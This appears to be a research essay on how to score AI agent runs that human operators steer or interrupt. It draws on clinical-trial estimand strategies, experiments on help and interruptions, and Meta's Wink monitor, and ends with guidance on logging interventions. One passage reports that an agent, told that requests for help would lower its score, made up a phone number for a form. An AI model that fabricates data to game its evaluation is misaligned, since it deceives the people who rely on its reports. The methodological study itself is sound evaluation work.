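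An evaluator with full access to an agent's language model can sometimes estimate the average result the agent would have achieved without the operator's messages. The model chooses each piece of text from a set of probabilities, which the evaluator can calculate both with and without the operator's message. The evaluator could then weight each steered run by the probability of the agent's later steps without the message, divided by their probability with it. The weighted average over many runs would equal the unaided average if the operator only sent messages and those messages ruled out nothing the unaided agent might have done.

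Reweighting would rarely work for a long run. Suppose the agent takes 20 steps after the message, and each would have been half as likely without it. The run's weight is then 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Runs that look like unaided ones would have large weights but would rarely occur. Park and colleagues had the same problem with their fastest pulls. The weights also can't correct for a run the operator stopped, or for work the operator did by hand.

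**A complete saved state.** The state of a simulated molecule consists of its atoms' positions and momenta and the program's settings, which all fit in a file. The state of an agent run includes the text the model has received, the files, any running programs, and everything outside the machine that the agent has affected. An evaluator can save all of this if the agent works in a sealed environment without a network connection. If the agent has sent an email or changed a record on a live website, restoring the files will not undo it.

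This condition therefore holds for some tasks but not others. Even where it holds, a restored agent may continue differently each time because sampling is random. Chin and colleagues needed only one continuation per setting when they returned to step 5,000, but an evaluator needs several from the same checkpoint to separate the effect of a message from chance.

Removing the effect of steering from a result requires a record of the action and a measure of its size. In physics, work measures what a pull did in a particular run, since it combines the force with the movement that actually took place. A log can preserve the exact words of a message, but it gives no comparable measure of what they did. The engineer's advice to look at the database writes would have changed little if the agent had been about to look there anyway. But the agent had spent three hours on the file reader, so the advice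 may have decided the outcome.

The number of bits in an expert's message does not limit how much the message can improve the result. In Sagawa and Ueda's theorem, the information is what the operator learns about the system by measuring it, but the engineer also used years of knowledge about databases that did not come from measuring the run. Also, no constant like kT converts bits into success at a task. If the agent had narrowed the problem down to the file reader or the database, a single bit could have turned failure into success.

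**A target defined independently of the steering.** This condition carries over best to agent runs. An agent that nobody helps has a definite success rate, whatever happened in the steered runs, just as ΔF is the same however anyone pulls. Other quantities depend on the steering, as the energy barriers depended on the paths the researcher drew by hand. For example, the time the engineer's agent took to finish depended partly on the engineer's help.

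A well-defined target is not necessarily recoverable from steered runs. Once the spring stops moving, a molecule can relax into an equilibrium that depends only on the temperature and the spring's final position. But the engineer's message stays in the text that the model receives at every later step, unless the harness removes or summarises it. Even then, the code that the agent wrote because of the message remains. This lasting effect is closer to the hysteresis that Chin and colleagues warned about. An evaluator who wants to know how often the agent would have fixed the import program on its own will usually have to run the agent without the engineer.

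## Choosing what a steered agent run is meant to measure

A company whose engineers will always watch an agent may care more about how well the engineers and the agent do together than about how often the agent succeeds without help. Statisticians use the word "estimand" for the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. The same set of logs can give very different numbers for different estimands.

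Suppose an evaluator runs an agent once on each of 100 tasks while an operator watches. The operator leaves 70 runs alone, and 56 of those succeed. The operator intervenes in the other 30, and 18 of those succeed. The evaluator could report a success rate of 74 per cent by counting every success, 56 per cent by treating all runs with interventions as failures, or 80 per cent by excluding those runs.

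### Four possible targets

The evaluator may want to know how the agent performs alone, which is the average of Y(π₀) in the notation of Sawarni and colleagues. This matters to anyone who plans to leave the agent unattended or worries that somebody else will.

A steered run can also measure the agent under a stated intervention policy, such as "answer the agent's questions, and step in after 20 minutes without progress". The target is then the average of Y(π) for a rule π that other people can follow, so the result should roughly hold for them too. If only the operator knows the rule, the average describes the agent with that operator and may not hold for anyone else.

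The evaluator can also measure how far the agent gets before the first intervention. This uses only the unassisted part of each run, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what would have happened later without help.

### Five strategies from clinical trials

Drug trials have a similar problem. Patients stop taking the drug, switch to another one, or receive "rescue medication" because the first drug isn't working well enough. The standard guideline on this is ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1), 2019). ICH is an international council in which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on technical rules. The FDA, the US drug regulator, publishes the same guideline as nonbinding advice.

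ICH calls these disturbances "intercurrent events". They happen after treatment begins and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. A human intervention in an agent run fits this definition well. Intercurrent events also happen in ordinary medical practice, so ICH does not treat them as flaws to avoid. It asks researchers to decide in advance how to account for each kind, and offers five strategies.

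| ICH strategy | How a steered run counts | Target in agent terms | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | By its final outcome, whatever the operator did | The agent under the policy, or with that operator | 74% |
| Hypothetical | By the outcome it would have had without the intervention | The agent alone | Between 56% and 86% |
| Composite variable | As a failure | Success without any help | 56% |
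| While on treatment | By what the agent did before the first intervention | Progress up to the first intervention | Needs a record of progress |
| Principal stratum | Not at all, if the operator would always step in on such a task | The agent on tasks where the operator would leave it alone | 80% at best a rough guide |

The treatment policy strategy needs the fewest assumptions because it counts only successes that actually happened. The evaluator adds the 56 and the 18 to get 74%. The FDA suggests reporting such a figure alongside the proportion of patients who used additional medication. The equivalent here is "74%, with interventions in 30% of runs".

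This strategy normally fails for events such as death, after which there is nothing left to measure. A stopped agent run, however, leaves files that a grader can score. If the policy requires the operator to stop hopeless runs, that score is a valid outcome of the policy, although it is weak evidence of what the agent would have achieved by carrying on.

The hypothetical strategy measures how often the agent would succeed alone, and the logs are much less informative about this. The 56 untouched successes count, assuming the operator's presence didn't affect them. Nobody knows how the 30 steered runs would have ended without intervention. If all of them would have failed, the agent's own success rate is 56%, and if all would have succeeded, it is 86%. An evaluator who assumes that no intervention ruined a run can lower the upper limit to 74%, because the 12 steered runs that failed would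 then have failed anyway.

Rerunning the 30 tasks without help (a later section describes how) would narrow the range further. If the reruns suggest that 5 of the 30 would have succeeded, the agent's own rate is about 61%, and the operator added an estimated 13 percentage points. Sawarni and colleagues call this difference the "policy gain" over never intervening. With one rerun per task, the count of 5 could easily have been 3 or 7 by chance. Without the reruns, the gain could be anywhere from minus 12 to plus 18 points, so the evaluator could not tell whether the operator had helped.

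"Without the intervention" is also ambiguous. ICH notes that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. Similarly, "if the operator had not helped" could mean that nobody was there to help or that the agent never got into difficulty. Only the first meaning describes the agent alone. The evaluator must then decide whether the agent should know that nobody will answer its questions, since it may wait for an answer if it expects one and guess if it doesn't.

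With the composite strategy, an intervention becomes part of the outcome. Counting every steered run as a failure gives a success rate of 56%, the same as the lowest possible rate for the agent alone. An operator who steps in at the first sign of trouble will lower this rate even if the agent doesn't change. The FDA also wants an event's score to reflect how bad the event is, so death may count differently from stopping a drug because of side effects. An evaluator could likewise give no credit to a run where the operator had to stop the agent from deleting a database, and full credit to one where the operator approved a routine request.

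To measure progress up to the first intervention, the evaluator needs intermediate milestones, such as the number of tests that pass at each point. The run in which the engineer redirected the agent to the database would count as three hours of work on the wrong part of the program. The evaluator also needs to report the time before the first intervention, because the agent's behavior affects it. Similarly, a drug can affect how long patients keep taking it, so the FDA asks researchers to report that time. An agent that needs intervention after ten minutes has had little time to do damage, so a count of its harmful actions before then would make it look safe.

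The principal stratum strategy limits the question to cases where the event would occur, or to cases where it would not. In the example, the 80% success rate (56 of 70) comes from the runs the operator actually left alone. It probably makes the agent look better than it is, since operators tend to step in when a run is going badly. It also describes those 70 runs better than a fixed set of tasks, because the agent might get stuck on different tasks next time.

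The FDA warns in particular against comparing treatments among only the patients who happened to avoid the event. Suppose a second agent attempts the same 100 tasks. The operator leaves only 40 of its runs alone and intervenes in the other 60, and 36 runs in each group succeed.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success among runs left alone | 80% | 90% |
| Success with interventions counted as failures | 56% | 36% |
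| Success under the operator's policy | 74% | 72% |

The second agent looks better among runs without interventions, perhaps only because the operator left it alone on the easiest tasks. It looks much worse if interventions count as failures. The two agents are almost equal under the operator's policy, but the operator intervened twice as often for the second. The FDA describes the same effect in trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, where extra medication can make the two groups of patients look alike even if the drugs differ.

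### Should tests of autonomy exclude people?

Several evaluators forbid all human contact once a run has started. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems, let participants run their own systems in its first round and could not verify how much people had contributed. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves, gave each one ten problems and 24 hours, and allowed no further interaction. The organisers again allowed only one attempt per question for First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). In October, First Proof (2026) reported that the best system had answered nine of the ten problems correctly without human input.

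Adamczewski and Bloom justify the same rule in *FrontierMath Erdős* by noting that when companies announce that an AI has solved an open problem, they often don't publish the prompts and conversations, so a skilled mathematician may have guided the search to an unknown degree. Their benchmark has 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and models work on them without guidance on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. These scores are compatible with the announcements because they measure what a model does alone on a fixed budget, while an announced proof may show what it can do with an expert and more money.

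Safety is another reason to test agents alone. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed its example protocol around systems that could carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without people being the bottleneck. An operator's hints would make a system look more dangerous than it is. But METR also includes systems that obtain human help themselves, by hiring or manipulating people, so a ban on all human contact would be too strict. Persuading a stranger to solve a captcha shows a relevant ability, unlike having the operator volunteer to solve it.

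Other researchers want tests to include people because people will be there when the agent is used. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, argue that evaluators should judge whole systems from their trajectories, including exchanges with users. Without a user to ask, evaluators can't measure how well an agent notices an unclear request and asks about it. Xuan and colleagues want tests to be interactive only where interaction is part of the ability being measured. They also found that most interactive benchmarks still score little besides final success, which can't distinguish an agent that recovered from its own mistake from one that never made a mistake.

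METR's *Research Update* shows what an unaided score can miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, worked alone on 18 real software tasks and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the results by hand and found none that a project could accept as it stood. The four of these that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of human repair on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent. Those estimates are rough, and repairs after a run are not interventions. Still, a manager deciding whether to give developers this agent needs to know how much of their time it saves, and would learn little about that from either the 38% pass rate or the lack of acceptable results.

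A steered evaluation is the better choice for that manager if its operators resemble the manager's own staff. It is the wrong choice, however realistic, for someone who worries about unattended agents. The two sides would resolve most of their dispute by stating which claim each wants to support.

The remaining disagreement is about which obstacles belong to the task. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend letting people remove obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and recording when, why and how they did so. Otherwise, they argue, a captcha or a rate limit can make a capable agent look incapable. They asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded after five interventions. They counted only one against the agent, which was needed because it had lost track of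 where its login details were. The other four dealt with steps that Apple requires a human to do or with a crashed program.

This way of counting suits the claim that an agent can handle Apple's submission process. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that app stores may soon face large numbers of spam submissions from agents. The required human steps do matter for that claim, because a spammer would still need a person to release each app, although they would set up the account only once.

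Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it would be judged on avoidable requests for help. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for the real one. The researchers suspect that their instructions may have encouraged this. Telling an agent that requests for help will lower its score can change how it behaves.

In medicine, the argument continues despite agreed terms. *Is Intention to Treat Still the Gold Standard* compares IQWiG and NICE, the German and English agencies that assess new treatments. "Intention to treat" means analysing patients in the group they were assigned to, whatever treatment they later took, much as the 74% includes every run, whatever the operator did. The two agencies appear to disagree about whether a company may instead estimate what would have happened if cancer patients had not switched treatments.

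### Repairs to broken infrastructure

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, consider a task valid only if agents with the ability under test can solve it and agents without that ability cannot. A server crash breaks this condition because it can stop a capable agent too. Repairing the server can restore the condition, as long as the agent gets no extra help, such as more time or a hint about what went wrong.

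Zhu and colleagues advise evaluators to detect interruptions in outside services, end the evaluation when one occurs, and tell the benchmark's users. They also advise clearing all leftover data before each new task. It makes sense to do the same before restarting a run, because an agent that finds its own half-finished work has a head start.

Three of the four systems in First Proof's second batch had technical trouble, and each case ended differently. ProofCouncil, which relied mainly on an OpenAI model, ran out of time on the sixth problem after repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. Abouzaid and colleagues left its entry blank, although they thought it could plausibly have earned the top grade. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry, and referees gave it the top grade. Timeouts corrupted at least four of the model calls made by a system from Princeton,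 but its answers still went to the referees.

With only ten problems, ProofCouncil's blank could change its score by up to ten percentage points. Keeping the blank is defensible because ProofCouncil's own time limit determined how long it would tolerate errors, and a user would have received no answer either. Allowing a retry is equally defensible if the aim is to compare how well the systems do mathematics. First Proof's published rules for the batch set a 24-hour limit and ruled out further interaction, but did not specify which runs would get a second attempt.

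It can also be unclear whether the agent is at fault for a failure. Kapoor and colleagues classified the crash in their App Store run as an infrastructure fault, which they describe as a judgement call. Their agent had administrator rights on the machine, and an agent with those rights could in principle cause a crash. When METR classified 152 failed runs in its preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it attributed 68 to real limits of the agent and 78 to "spurious" problems that seemed easy to fix. The spurious category includes more than broken infrastructure, but how an evaluator treats it affects about half of the failures.

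FDA guidance allows a different strategy for each kind of event, which suits these cases. Suppose that in 10 of the 30 steered runs the operator only restarted a crashed server, and that 8 of those 10 succeeded. An evaluator could score these ten runs by their outcomes and count the other 20 steered runs as failures, which would raise the result from 56% to 64%. Dropping the ten runs would give 62%. If the restarts gave the agent no extra help, the ten outcomes also show how the agent does alone on a working server, so the possible range for its unaided success rate narrows to between 64% and 84%.

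An evaluator who excludes some runs should apply the same criterion to every run it could affect. In its study of software tasks, METR noticed that some agents had found the original human solution online. It excluded those runs, then checked all the other runs on the same tasks and found a few more where this had happened.

Checking only the failed runs for faults, and rerunning those affected, can push a score above what the agent would achieve if nothing ever broke. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its runs when everything works and in 50% when a tool stops responding for a while. The evaluator finds the failed runs that had the faulty tool and reruns them with the tool working. Half of the disrupted runs had already succeeded, and 60% of the other half now succeed, so 80% of the disrupted runs count as successes. To avoid this, the evaluator can identify the disrupted runs from the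 server's records before looking at any scores, and rerun all of them, including those that succeeded.

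## How much interventions change what agents achieve

An agent on a long task has many chances to make a mistake that ruins the result, so an operator who repairs a single mistake can turn a probable failure into a probable success. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making such a mistake at each step. It gets through a 100-step task without one 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). It makes exactly one another 37% of the time, so an operator who can repair one mistake doubles the success rate to 74%.

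### What one repair is worth

For a task of n steps and an error probability of p per step, the success rate is (1 − p)ⁿ without help. One repair adds np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability of exactly one error. With p at 1%, this gives:

| Steps in the task | No repair | One repair | Two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 74% | 92% |
| 300 | 5% | 20% | 42% |

With no repairs, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. That length rises to about 168 steps with one repair and about 267 with two. Each extra repair adds roughly 100 steps because the agent averages about that many steps between errors.

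A single repair by the operator raises the success rate most when the task has about 100 steps. An agent seldom needs help with a ten-step task, and in a 300-step task it usually makes more errors than the operator can repair. Two evaluators could therefore test the same agent with the same operator and disagree about whether help matters, just because one chose longer tasks.

The calculation assumes that the error rate is constant, that the operator notices every error in time, and that a repair leaves the run as if the error had never happened. If the operator catches only half of the errors, the success rate on 100 steps rises to 55% instead of 74%.

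### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant failure rate roughly fitted METR's results on 170 software, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks. Ord measured a task's length by how long it takes a human, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Each agent then has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time, and doubling the length squares the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, so it should complete two-hour tasks about a quarter of the time. The model also predicts that it completes 19-minute tasks 80% of the time, reasonably close to METR's estimate of 15 minutes for that success rate.

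A constant failure rate would mean that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from their own mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly on long tasks, perhaps because people correct themselves more often. An agent that corrects itself leaves less for an operator to fix, so an operator's repairs should help less as agents get better at correcting themselves.

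Later analyses do not support a constant rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. An analysis by Hamilton also suggests a decline. But Zhao proved that the curves used in such analyses can't show whether the rate declines within a task. Even if easy and hard tasks each had a constant failure rate, the combined curve would look like a declining one, because the agent rarely completes long tasks that are also hard.

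How much a repair raises the success rate depends on how errors are spread across tasks. Suppose half of the 100-step tasks are so easy that the agent never fails, and the other half have a 2% risk of failure at each step. The average risk is 1% per step, and one repair per run raises the success rate from 57% to 70%. This gain of 13.5 percentage points is smaller than the 37 points if every task had a 1% risk at each step, because the errors are concentrated in tasks where one repair is often not enough.

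Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations, but only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open models. In all four, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. An agent's error rate may therefore depend on the length of the whole task, so it is risky to predict the value of help on long tasks from results on short ones.

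### Help on a fixed set of tasks

Experiments can measure the value of help directly by giving an agent the same tasks with and without help. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system whose agents browse the web, write code and read files, and can ask the user for help. Its developers tested it on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with a language model playing the user. This simulated user had no tools. In one version it was a stronger model than the one the agents used, and in the other it was the same model but had a human-written plan for each question.

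| Simulated user | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
| Stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Same model with a written plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The developers present this as evidence that even light feedback is valuable. But the requests for help can explain only part of the gain. With the written plan, the agents answered about 35 more questions correctly than they did alone, but asked for help on only about 16. The simulated user also commented on their plan before they started work, and supplied the final answer itself on the 18% of questions where they failed to give one. In about 6% of the cases where the agents did answer, it gave the answer away. The 51.9% therefore measures the agents and the simulated user together, and the agents may have contributed little to some of the correct answers.

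The developers call their result a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. But real users also let errors pass. In a separate study in *Magentic-UI*, 12 people supervised three tasks at once. One noticed that the system had returned five recipes out of six and decided that was good enough. Another saw it looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and trusted the result anyway.

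In *CowPilot*, Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) tested help from real people. Their browser extension shows each of the agent's proposed actions for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can also take over, do a few steps by hand and return control to the agent. Three of the researchers acted as users on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites.

| | Success rate | Agent steps per task | Human steps per task |
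|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, people took 15% of the steps, and success nearly doubled. They mostly stepped in when the agent was repeating an invalid action or had made an obvious mistake, such as opening the customer list to look for an order. This resembles the repair in the arithmetic above, where one correct action at the right moment keeps the later steps from being wasted.

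Llama 8B, a much smaller model, improved even more, from 4% to 81%. But people working without an agent succeeded 89% of the time, so the 81% reflects the people's ability more than the model's. The model did save them more than half of their steps. An evaluator who saw only the steered scores would think the two models were fairly close in ability.

The GPT-4o result is also less certain than it looks. Its lead over people working alone is fewer than two tasks out of 27. The three researchers knew the system well, and they ran the same tasks in both modes, so they may have learned from one mode how to help in the other.

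Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, ran a larger comparison with 12 recent models and 61 programming tasks. Each model worked on every task with all the requirements given at the start, with the requirements given in stages, and with stages plus reports of what was still broken. The final requirements and tests were the same in all three conditions. Average success was 40.3% with everything at the start, 51.6% with stages, and 64.1% with stages and reports.

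The stages helped, although they added nothing to the final specification. They gave the model a new session for each part of the task, so it could concentrate on one part at a time. The corrections had the advantage of coming from the same kind of checks that decided the final score. A user without such tests would find fewer of the faults.

Help also narrowed the gaps between some models. GPT-6 Astra led Grok 4.6 by 31 percentage points when both had all the requirements at the start, but by only 8 when they got the requirements in stages and received corrections. Between the same two conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 went from 13 points apart to a tie. A ranking of steered agents may therefore differ from a ranking of the same agents working alone.

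An agent can gain little from corrections either because it hardly needs them or because it can't use them. Adding corrections to the stages raised the success rates of GPT-6 Astra and Tencent's Hy3 by the same 3.3 points. Without corrections, GPT-6 Astra already completed 69% of the tasks, while Hy3 completed 33%. Hy3 received twice as many correction messages as GPT-6 Astra but made little use of them.

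These experiments also show that telling an agent what is wrong often doesn't fix the problem, whereas the arithmetic assumed that every repair works. When a stage failed its tests and the model received corrections, it got everything working within two attempts only 15.4% of the time. Sometimes it fixed the reported fault but left another requirement unmet. If an operator's repairs in the 100-step example worked that rarely, one repair would raise success from 37% to only 42%. This comparison is rough because a failed stage is usually a bigger problem than one bad step.

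### Longer tasks in conversation

Data from ordinary use show a much larger gap between aided and unaided work, but the people in these data chose their own tasks. Anthropic (2026) compared two samples of a million records each from November 2025 for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its model Claude. One sample came from conversations on Claude.ai, where users can reply and correct the model. The other contained only single exchanges from the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude.

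In the API sample, success fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In the conversations, it fell more slowly and would reach 50% at about 19 hours. METR estimated the 50% point for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the data, at 2 hours on a fixed set of software tasks.

The 19-hour figure is extrapolated from a straight line. It also depends on how well Claude can assess its own work from the conversation, because Claude estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether Claude had succeeded.

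Anthropic gives two explanations for the gap. Users in a conversation can break a complex task into smaller steps and correct the model after each one. They also choose which tasks to bring, and may avoid those they expect the model to fail at, whereas businesses that use the API look for tasks that suit automation.

Either the corrections or the choice of tasks could account for the whole gap. In the earlier arithmetic, three perfect repairs would make the task that an agent completes half the time five times as long, which is about the same as the increase from 3.5 to 19 hours. But suppose instead that corrections have no effect, and that ten-hour tasks come in two kinds. Claude completes 70% of the first kind and 20% of the second. If the first kind makes up 90% of the conversations but only half of the API requests, the success rates will be 65% for conversations and 45% for API requests,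 a difference due entirely to the choice of tasks.

CowPilot and the programming experiment avoid this problem because every task appears in every mode. Their gains can't come from users' choice of tasks, though they may not hold for the tasks that users would choose. The Economic Index describes real use, and its 19 hours may be a fair guide to what people get done with Claude, but it can't show how much of that is due to their corrections. Measuring that would require assigning the same tasks to both modes, or deciding at random when a person helps, as some researchers have done with reviews of agents' tool calls.

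### Recovery after automated corrections

Meta has measured, on a much larger scale, what happens after a correction. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors the company's coding agents. Every few steps, a language model checks the run for three kinds of misbehaviour: departing from the user's instructions, repeating the same steps without progress, and repeatedly failing to use a tool. If it finds one, the system adds advice, hidden from the user, to the agent's conversation. These corrections are automatic, but they resemble the short messages that an operator might send.

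Nanda and colleagues examined 10,554 runs that received such advice. The agent recovered in 91% of the runs with a single correction (4,723 of 5,194) and in 79% of those with several (4,238 of 5,360).

Another language model judged whether the agent had recovered, based on the run up to the correction and the next 15 steps. It counted a recovery if the flagged misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress, whether or not the agent completed its task. For example, an agent that kept opening the same unchanged file recovered if it stopped opening that file and moved on, even if the code it then wrote didn't work.

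When the researchers checked some of these verdicts by hand, they agreed with about 86% of the recoveries. If the same rate holds for all runs with a single correction, the confirmed recovery rate falls from 91% to about 78%. The true figure could be higher, since the judging model counted unclear cases as failures.

Separating runs with one correction from runs with several also inflates the 91% recovery rate. If the first correction fails, Wink will probably detect the same misbehaviour again and send another, which moves the run into the group with several corrections. The single-correction group therefore contains mostly runs in which the first correction worked or the agent recovered by itself. The recovery rate across both groups is 85%.

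Some of these agents would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues noticed that when the advice arrived late, the agent had sometimes already corrected itself. They therefore ran a separate experiment in which Wink looked for misbehaviour in two random groups of runs but sent advice in only one. It found misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks with advice and in 18.6% without. The advice reduced misbehaviour by about a fifth, a much smaller effect than the 91% recovery rate suggests. The two measures differ, though, because an agent that stops one misbehaviour can start another.

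A 15-day trial also compared the agents with Wink on and off. With Wink on, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% with it off. The agents used 5.3% less text per session, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often. These savings matter to a company with thousands of developers, but none of the measures shows whether the agents completed more tasks.

### When interruptions make agents do worse

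Whether an interruption seems to help depends partly on what the uninterrupted agent knew. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, the uninterrupted agent lacked information that the task required. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% to 42% when three messages supplied this information, but this increase doesn't show whether receiving the information halfway through is worse than having it from the start.

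Even so, some interrupted agents failed at tasks that they completed when uninterrupted. Zou and colleagues call these cases rare, as each model had only one to five among 165 tasks in which the message added a requirement. But most uninterrupted runs failed, so there were few successes to lose. Across the six models, 105 uninterrupted runs succeeded, and in 20 of these cases the interrupted run failed. Some of the 20 may be due to chance.

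In one example of this kind of failure, the agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user added that the journey should start from a place called Randyland. The agent acknowledged the message but left the starting point from the earlier instruction in the website's form, so it reported times for the wrong journey.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) changed a detail in a mathematics or programming problem, let the model reason about it for a while, and then sent a correction that restored the original problem. When the correction came late, accuracy fell by up to 60% compared with giving the model the original problem from the start. The models had all the information they needed by the end, so the loss came from how and when they received it.

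In most of these failures, the model's reasoning expressed doubt about the correction. For example, one model was told partway through that a score started at 1, not 0. It then reread the original problem, which still gave 0, and its reasoning began to go back and forth about which was right. Wu and colleagues could often prevent this by adding a few sentences, written as if by the model, saying that the user had confirmed the change. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems, but only reduced it on the harder sets and in programming.

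The researchers also found problems when they put the models under time pressure. When they asked a model to answer faster, it sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and answered incorrectly, which lowered accuracy by up to 30%. When they cut off the reasoning, the model often continued it inside the answer, which could then be ten times as long as usual. Telling an agent to hurry may therefore worsen its result, and cutting off its reasoning may not save much time.

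These were mostly small open models working on single problems, with no tools or websites. But newer agents have the same difficulty with longer tasks. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) let coding agents work on a task for a while, saved the complete state, and continued from it twice, much as Chin and colleagues did with their fluid simulation. One branch continued unchanged, while the other introduced a change relevant to the task: a colleague edited the code, a tool stopped accepting the old commands, or the user revised the goal.

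All 17 agents did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged branches and 25% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 62% of the unchanged branches and 18% of the changed ones. When GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the unchanged branch, it also succeeded in the changed one less than a third of the time.

This drop is partly due to the agent often having a harder task in the changed branch, where it had to meet the new conditions, preserve any work that was still valid, and sometimes obtain fresh evidence. In one case, a colleague added a feature to the code while the agent was working. The agent used the feature at first, then deleted it while fixing the original bug. The run counted as a failure because of the deletion, which the original tests alone would have missed, since all 39 passed.

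Success depended heavily on the kind of change. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in both branches more than 60% of the time when a user had edited the code. No agent succeeded in both branches when a tool or its login session changed, or when evidence had gone out of date. Agents may handle a user's edits better because an edit is easy to find when they next read the file, whereas nothing in an old test result shows that it no longer applies. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

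The effect of timing was less consistent. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in both branches 20 percentage points less often when changes came late than when they came early. Several weaker agents did slightly better with late changes.

The timing and content of the messages may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Feng and colleagues, whose models did better when they received the requirements in stages. Those models had finished responding before the next request arrived, and each request added to what they had already built. In the interruption experiments, the message usually arrived in the middle of the work and made part of it wrong, as an operator's correction often does.

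Results from another coding benchmark, *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), partly fit this explanation. In the first three rounds of a task, agents passed 43% of the rounds that extended earlier work, 32% of those that corrected it, and 25% of those that conflicted with earlier instructions. In rounds four to six, all three rates were about 24%. By then, even a simple extension had to fit into code that the agent had already revised several times.

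## Recording interventions so that a run can be interpreted

The effect of a correction depends on when it arrives and what the agent is doing, so the log needs to record both along with the operator's words. The evaluator also needs to write down the intervention policy before the run, and to report the policy and the log afterwards.

### Before the run

Souza and colleagues' method for steering simulations has seven steps, three of which come before the program starts. In those three, the scientists map the program's inputs and outputs, choose which data it will report, and mark the points where it will accept changes. The method leaves the user to judge when to step in. An evaluator of agents should decide that in advance too.

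For the data-import task, the policy could be:

- One engineer, who has not seen a solution, checks the run every hour and sees the log, the test results and the latest timings.
- After two checks in a row with no gain in speed, the engineer may send one message. It may name the part of the program to work on, but not how to change it.
- The engineer restarts crashed services without comment, and the agent gets back only the time it lost.
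- The engineer stops the run only if the agent is about to touch live customer data.
- The evaluator scores every run by its outcome and reports the interventions next to the score.

Hourly checks give every run the same number of chances to get help, whereas an engineer who watches when they have time will help more on quiet days. The limit on the message keeps a hint from becoming a solution. The policy should also specify what to tell the agent about the available help.

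An operator who sees a danger the policy didn't foresee should act and mark the log entry as a deviation. If the team changes the policy partway through a study, it should give the new policy its own version number, because runs before and after the change measure different things.

### During the run

The first six rows of this table apply to simulations as well as agents. The last four matter mainly for agents.

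| What to record | What nobody can estimate without it |
|---|---|
| Who acted, and what they knew about the task | How much the result depends on that operator |
| When they acted, and when the change reached the model | How far the agent got without help |
| What they had seen | What prompts this operator to help, and so what another operator would do |
| What they changed, old and new | The effect of any particular kind of help |
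| Their reason | The score if repairs and hints count differently |
| The state of the run, such as test results and the agent's next planned action | How similar runs without help turned out |
| Model and harness versions, and sampling settings | The success rate of any identifiable agent |
| The full text the model received | How likely the agent's later steps were without the message |
| A snapshot of the environment | How this run would have continued without the change |
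| Each time the operator looked and did nothing | How often the operator helps an agent in trouble |

It isn't always obvious who acted. METR runs evaluations through a channel that lets someone approve an agent's tool calls, send it messages or cancel its run. According to METR's *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)*, a script or another AI agent can use the same channel, and METR supplies a sample script that approves or rejects everything. Evaluators can also set a timeout after which the system rejects unanswered calls. A rejection may therefore come from a person, a program or a timeout, and only a person's rejection is an intervention.

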